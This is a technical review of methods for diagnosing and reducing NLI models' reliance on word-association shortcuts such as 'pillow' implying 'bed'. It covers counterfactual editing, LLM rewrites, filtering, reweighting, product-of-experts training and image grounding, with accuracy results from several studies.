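A model may also answer neutral just because the words are unfamiliar. The test therefore needs some true entailments with invented words, such as "A man rests his head on a soft dax" followed by "A man rests his head on a dax". If the model gets these wrong too, its neutral answers to the other items mean little. McKenna and colleagues saw a similar problem with their placeholders, which reduced the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised from 92.3% to 75.7%.

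A model that answers correctly without the premise may be recalling the answer rather than relying on a cue. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* removed the evidence from yes/no biomedical questions, and five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. The study found few cues in the questions and suggests that the models had already learned many of the answers.

The researcher can also ask the model to explain its answer, using a separate run because the request may change the answer. Two people then record whether the explanation uses the word association as a reason, as in "He has a pillow, so he must be in bed". Counting mentions of beds would be misleading, because a model can also mention them to reject the inference, as in "Pillows are often on beds, but he could be on a sofa".

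An explanation that relies on the association supports the suspicion, but the model may have produced it to justify an answer it reached in another way. The model may also have used the association without mentioning it. Comparing the explanation with the result of the word replacement helps in both cases. If the model cites the pillow but still answers entailment when "towel" replaces "pillow", the pillow probably wasn't necessary for the answer. If the answer changes to neutral but neither explanation mentions the pillow or the towel, the explanations omit something that affected the answer.

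## Reducing a model's reliance on word associations

If "pillow" and "bed" nearly always go with one label in the training data, a model can usually predict that label without using the rest of the premise. One remedy is to add examples that contain both words but have other labels. Changing the data is the easiest remedy to try because the model and the training program stay the same. Most published remedies target single-word cues or lexical overlap, so their gains may not carry over to word pairs.

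### Examples edited by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired crowd workers to edit 2,500 SNLI pairs. In one task, the workers rewrote the premise to fit each of the two other labels, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. In a separate task, they rewrote the hypothesis instead. Three other people checked each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Each revision took about four minutes and cost 65 cents.

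Each original pair and its edits form a group of five. Three of the five share a hypothesis but have different labels, so a model that ignores the premise can get only one of those three right. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on different data.

| Training data | Original SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
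| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the same number of examples, the edits raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it by 4.3 points on ordinary SNLI. They also made the hypothesis less informative by itself. A hypothesis-only network scored 69.0% on SNLI after training on the full dataset and 44.0% after training on the mixture. About 9 points of that drop come from the smaller training set, since the network scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs.

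Whether an edit weakens a word association depends on which words it keeps. In one example, a man is standing on the bank of a river, and the hypothesis "He is fishing" is neutral. A worker turned this into a contradiction by adding that the man has only a camera. The new pair keeps the words "river" and "fishing", so it is evidence against relying on their association.

An edit can also strengthen a word association. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a man in front of a grill, and the hypothesis "A man is outside" is labeled as entailment. A worker replaced "grill" with "chair" to make the pair neutral. A model trained on both versions could learn to infer "outside" from "grill", although people also grill indoors. People who commission edits to weaken an association should therefore ask editors to keep both associated words.

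*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that the edited data didn't help models generalise to other data better than the same amount of ordinary data, and could make them less robust on challenge examples. This may be because editors often make the same kinds of change, so a model learns to rely on those changes and neglects other words that matter. Training on edited examples can also introduce new cues, such as the link between "not" and contradiction that Rajani and colleagues found.

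Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish edited pairs from original ones. It did no better, or only slightly better, than always guessing "edited". But this check can't show whether an inserted word predicts a label. For example, "alone" was among the ten words that workers most often added to a premise to turn a neutral pair into a contradiction. Unlike the original premises, most edited ones appear with only one label, so counting premise words again and training a classifier only on premises are worthwhile checks.

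### Premises rewritten by a language model

In December 2025, Román Jaimes automated this kind of editing. The method first finds two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that predict a label, using this score:

score = log(count of phrase with label) × log( p(label | phrase) / p(label) )

Taking the logarithm of the count keeps very common phrases such as "in the" from dominating the list. "In bed" is in the top ten for contradiction because 94% of the hypotheses containing it have that label.

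GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premises of examples containing these phrases so that the correct label changed. Two language models had to approve each rewrite. This produced 14,631 new training pairs to go with the same number of originals. The model under study was ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT. It scored 89.4% on SNLI with both the premise and the hypothesis, and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone.

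Román Jaimes trained the model further in two ways. One used only the originals and their rewrites, and the other added an equally large random sample of SNLI, redrawn each epoch. The contrast set in the table contains 468 original validation examples and their rewrites.

| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Contrast set accuracy | Original and rewrite both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
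| Originals and rewrites only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| With fresh SNLI samples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary examples reduced the drop on SNLI from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing the gain. This is an easy precaution for any remedy that adds unusual training data.

The gain is harder to interpret because the same procedure produced both the training and test rewrites. The model may have partly learned how GPT-5 mini edits premises. Testing on rewrites by people or a different language model would help rule this out.

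The method targets phrases in the hypothesis rather than word pairs, and it may even encourage word matching. The prompt for creating an entailment required a premise that explicitly confirms the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "A tall human standing", GPT-5 mini added "tall" to the premise, so a model could get that example right just by matching words across the sentences.

The method could also make the pillow error more common. "In bed" favours contradiction in SNLI, while the association between "pillow" and "bed" may favour entailment. If the new training weakens only the first tendency, the model may predict entailment more often. Running the crossed test for "pillow" and "bed" before and after training would show whether this happens.

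A version for associated words could start from a list of such pairs, keep both words in every rewrite, and ask for examples of all three labels. Román Jaimes turned neutral examples into entailments or contradictions but generated no new neutral ones, which are the most useful kind here. The instructions to the judging models would also need to change, because the models were told to assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent, which would make the pillow and bed pair a contradiction.

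For single words, a much smaller dataset can be enough. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, put cue words such as "nobody" and "cats" at the start of 3,000 hypotheses, spread evenly across the labels. They trained ELECTRA-Small further on these and 3,000 unchanged examples. Its accuracy on entailments with an added cue word rose from 25.8% to 90.1%, while accuracy on ordinary entailments fell by 1.3 points. But the added words make the hypotheses ungrammatical, as in "nobody a woman makes a purchase", so the model may only have learned to ignore a stray first word.

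### Filtering out examples that strengthen a cue

Instead of rewriting examples, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, generated many new ones and rejected those that would strengthen a cue. Their method has three main steps:

1. GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI, writes new sentence pairs with labels. RoBERTa-large removes those whose labels it finds doubtful.
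2. A program calculates z-scores for the examples accepted so far. The features are words, two-word phrases, hypothesis length, lexical overlap, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model.
3. The program rejects a new example if it contains one of the features most strongly tied to its label. It then updates the z-scores and continues with the next batch.

At first, the filter rejected about 85% of the pairs generated for SNLI because GPT-2 had learned the dataset's cues. Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to avoid those cues. Generating more data without a filter would have strengthened them.

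Adding filtered examples to the full SNLI dataset raised BERT's accuracy from 80.3% to 81.8% on the hard test examples, which are those a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at about 90.5%. Filtering SNLI as well raised accuracy on the hard examples to 82.8% but lowered it on the ordinary test set to 88.1%. The same treatment of MultiNLI raised accuracy on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%. RoBERTa-large improved less, by 1.5 points on the hard SNLI examples and 2.9 points on HANS.

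These tests measure the kinds of cue that the filter removes, so they aren't evidence of an effect on word pairs. The new training sets are also much larger than the originals, which may explain part of the gains.

Adding word pairs to the filter's feature list would help only with frequent pairs, and someone would first have to exempt legitimate ones such as "dog" and "animal". To check for new cues, it makes sense to count features the filter didn't use, since it has already reduced the others.

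### Changing how much each example counts

Reweighting keeps every example but makes some count more during training. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* tested this on SNLI. It looked for a weight qᵢ for each example such that, for every word and label:

(sum of qᵢ over examples with the word and label) / (sum of qᵢ over examples with the word) = 1/3

The method minimised the squared differences from this target across 3,866 words, counting a word if it occurred in either the premise or the hypothesis. During training, it multiplied each example's loss by the example's weight and by the size of the dataset.

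The word "nobody" shows why balancing is difficult. It occurs in 2,368 contradictions in the training set but in only 13 other examples. To balance that word alone, each of the 13 would need, on average, about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. A model could memorise those 13 examples without learning how "nobody" affects other sentences.

With the weights, the average difference from the target fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points on SNLI but rose from 2.2 to 8.4 on MultiNLI. Validation accuracy changed by about a point on the datasets where reweighting worked.

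The study then tested whether the trained models still relied on the cues. Among SNLI test examples containing any of 137 strong cue words, it compared accuracy on those with the word's usual label and those with another label. The table gives the probability that errors spread at random would favor the usual labels by at least as much as observed.

| Model | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
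| RoBERTa-large, three runs | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| BiLSTM | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |

Evidence of bias was still overwhelming after reweighting. Earlier training on general text can't explain the BiLSTM's result, because the BiLSTM was trained only on SNLI. But these probabilities measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias, so they can't be used to work out what share of the bias remained. According to the study, SNLI examples with unusual labels may also be of lower quality, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

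Some bias may have remained because balancing single words made phrases less balanced. In a sample of 200 two-word phrases, the average difference between a phrase's label shares and the overall shares rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points. The study concludes that changing the training data may not be enough to remove bias.

The SNLI result alone does not support a conclusion that strong, because the weights removed only about 30% of the average imbalance for single words. They removed about 70% on QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question. The evidence of bias in the BiLSTM also weakened much more on QNLI than on SNLI, from 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, although phrases became less balanced.

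The method doesn't balance pairs of premise and hypothesis words, and it could make their imbalance worse, as it did for phrases. Repeating the word-pair counts with each example counted by its weight instead of as 1 would show whether it does. Extending the method to balance pairs would be difficult, because a pair with only six examples might need extreme weights.

### Training against a weak model's mistakes

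Product-of-experts training changes the objective instead of the data. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, first trained a small model called TinyBERT on MultiNLI, expecting it to learn mostly shortcuts. They then trained BERT-base while adding the two models' scores for each label j:

eʲ = wʲ + mʲ

Here w is the weak model's score, m is the main model's, and e is the combined score used to calculate the loss. Adding the scores has the same effect as multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling the products to add up to 1. Only the main model changes during this stage, and it makes predictions without the weak model afterwards.

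Suppose the main model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The last two columns show how strongly training pushes up its score for the correct label, which is 1 minus the probability of that label. (All numbers are invented.)

| Weak model's probabilities | Correct label | Combined probability of correct label | Ordinary push | Push with product of experts |
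|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | neutral | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | neutral | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | entailment | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The pillow and bed pair could be an example of the first row. The weak model is confidently wrong, so the main model learns more from the example than usual. In the last row, the weak model is confidently right, so the main model learns almost nothing from the example.

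This reduces reliance on word associations only if the weak model makes mistakes based on them. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. It wrongly predicted contradiction in 46%, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis. It wrongly predicted entailment in 51%, mostly where the sentences shared at least five words. Only about 8% of the errors were entailment answers without such overlap, where mistakes like the pillow one are most likely to appear. The researchers were checking for known cues, so they may have missed association errors among the rest.

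The table shows how the method affected BERT-base. The last row combines the product-of-experts loss with a smaller amount of the ordinary loss.

| Training | MultiNLI | MultiNLI hard | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 77.0% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product of experts | 81.4% | 76.5% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| Combined | 83.3% | 77.6% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

Product-of-experts training alone improved accuracy on non-entailed HANS items by 30 points but lowered it on entailed ones by 17. Part of the gain may therefore come from predicting entailment less often. The scores on hard MultiNLI examples hardly changed.

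Wu and colleagues combined the method with filtered data, using a weak model given only the hypothesis. Accuracy on hard SNLI examples was 84.5%, compared with 82.9% using the original data. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.3% to 87.7%.

A practitioner could target associations by giving the weak model only pairs of different words, one from each sentence. But such a model would also learn that "sofa" supports "couch" and "dog" supports "animal". Because it would be confidently right about these pairs, training would do little to teach them to the main model, which has to make predictions without the weak model.

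When Sanh and colleagues used a larger weak model, with 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS items right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MultiNLI. The weak model had learned much of the real task along with the shortcuts, so the main model learned mostly from the weak model's mistakes.

Removing all word associations would cause a similar loss even with a different method. An association can also be reasonable evidence when a sentence is ambiguous, so the aim should be a model that lets the rest of the premise override it.

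To check for a new shortcut, one can compare the model's answers on two sets of related word pairs before and after training. One set contains valid entailments, such as "sofa" and "couch", and the other contains neutral pairs, such as "pillow" and "bed". If accuracy rises on the neutral pairs but falls on the entailments, the model may just have become less likely to answer "entailment". Counting words in the training data won't reveal a new shortcut, because the data haven't changed.

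### Turning the premise into an image

In *Don't Learn, Ground* (November 2025), Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues did no NLI training. They used an image generator to turn the premise into a picture, and GPT-4o labelled the hypotheses from the picture. In a second version, they used the model BLIP to measure how well each hypothesis matched the picture. They labelled the best match entailment, the worst contradiction and the remaining one neutral. This ranking requires one hypothesis of each kind, which ordinary use doesn't provide.

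The table compares these methods with text-only models on 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI examples, using pictures by the image generator DALL-E 3.

| Method | Easy | Hard | Hard, neutral only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, text | 98.9% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o, text | 96.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, image | 90.6% | 74.7% | 42.8% |
| BLIP, image | 70.3% | 69.1% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o scored about 11 points lower on the hard examples when given an image instead of the text, but the image methods seemed less dependent on hypothesis cues. When Ignatev and colleagues replaced every premise with "Something is happening", RoBERTa still scored 23.3 points higher on easy examples than on hard ones. For GPT-4o with images, the difference was only 8.5 points. This test is also useful for checking for new cues in the hypothesis.

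The image version of GPT-4o also got 85.0% of items right on a test of whether word overlap misleads models, compared with 65.5% for RoBERTa and 56.0% for BLIP. For example, "The dog laughs" reuses words from "The girl who greets the dog laughs" but doesn't follow from it. There is no text-only GPT-4o score for this test, so the advantage over RoBERTa may come from GPT-4o itself rather than from the image.

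The method could worsen errors caused by word associations, because a picture usually has to show details that a text can leave open. For example, one premise says that three men are by the water, and the neutral hypothesis says they are by a lake. If the generator draws the water as a lake, the hypothesis looks true. Likewise, the generator may well add a bed to a picture of a man resting his head on a pillow. The picture would then support the wrong answer that the word association suggests.

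Ignatev and colleagues found that the generators tended to include a doubtful object, such as a bed, in all five pictures of a premise or in none. This limits the benefit of drawing several pictures, which should help when only some of them show the object. With a majority vote over five DALL-E 3 pictures, accuracy on hard neutral examples was only 38.6%. Anyone who tries this method should therefore count how often the pictures show objects that the premise doesn't mention.
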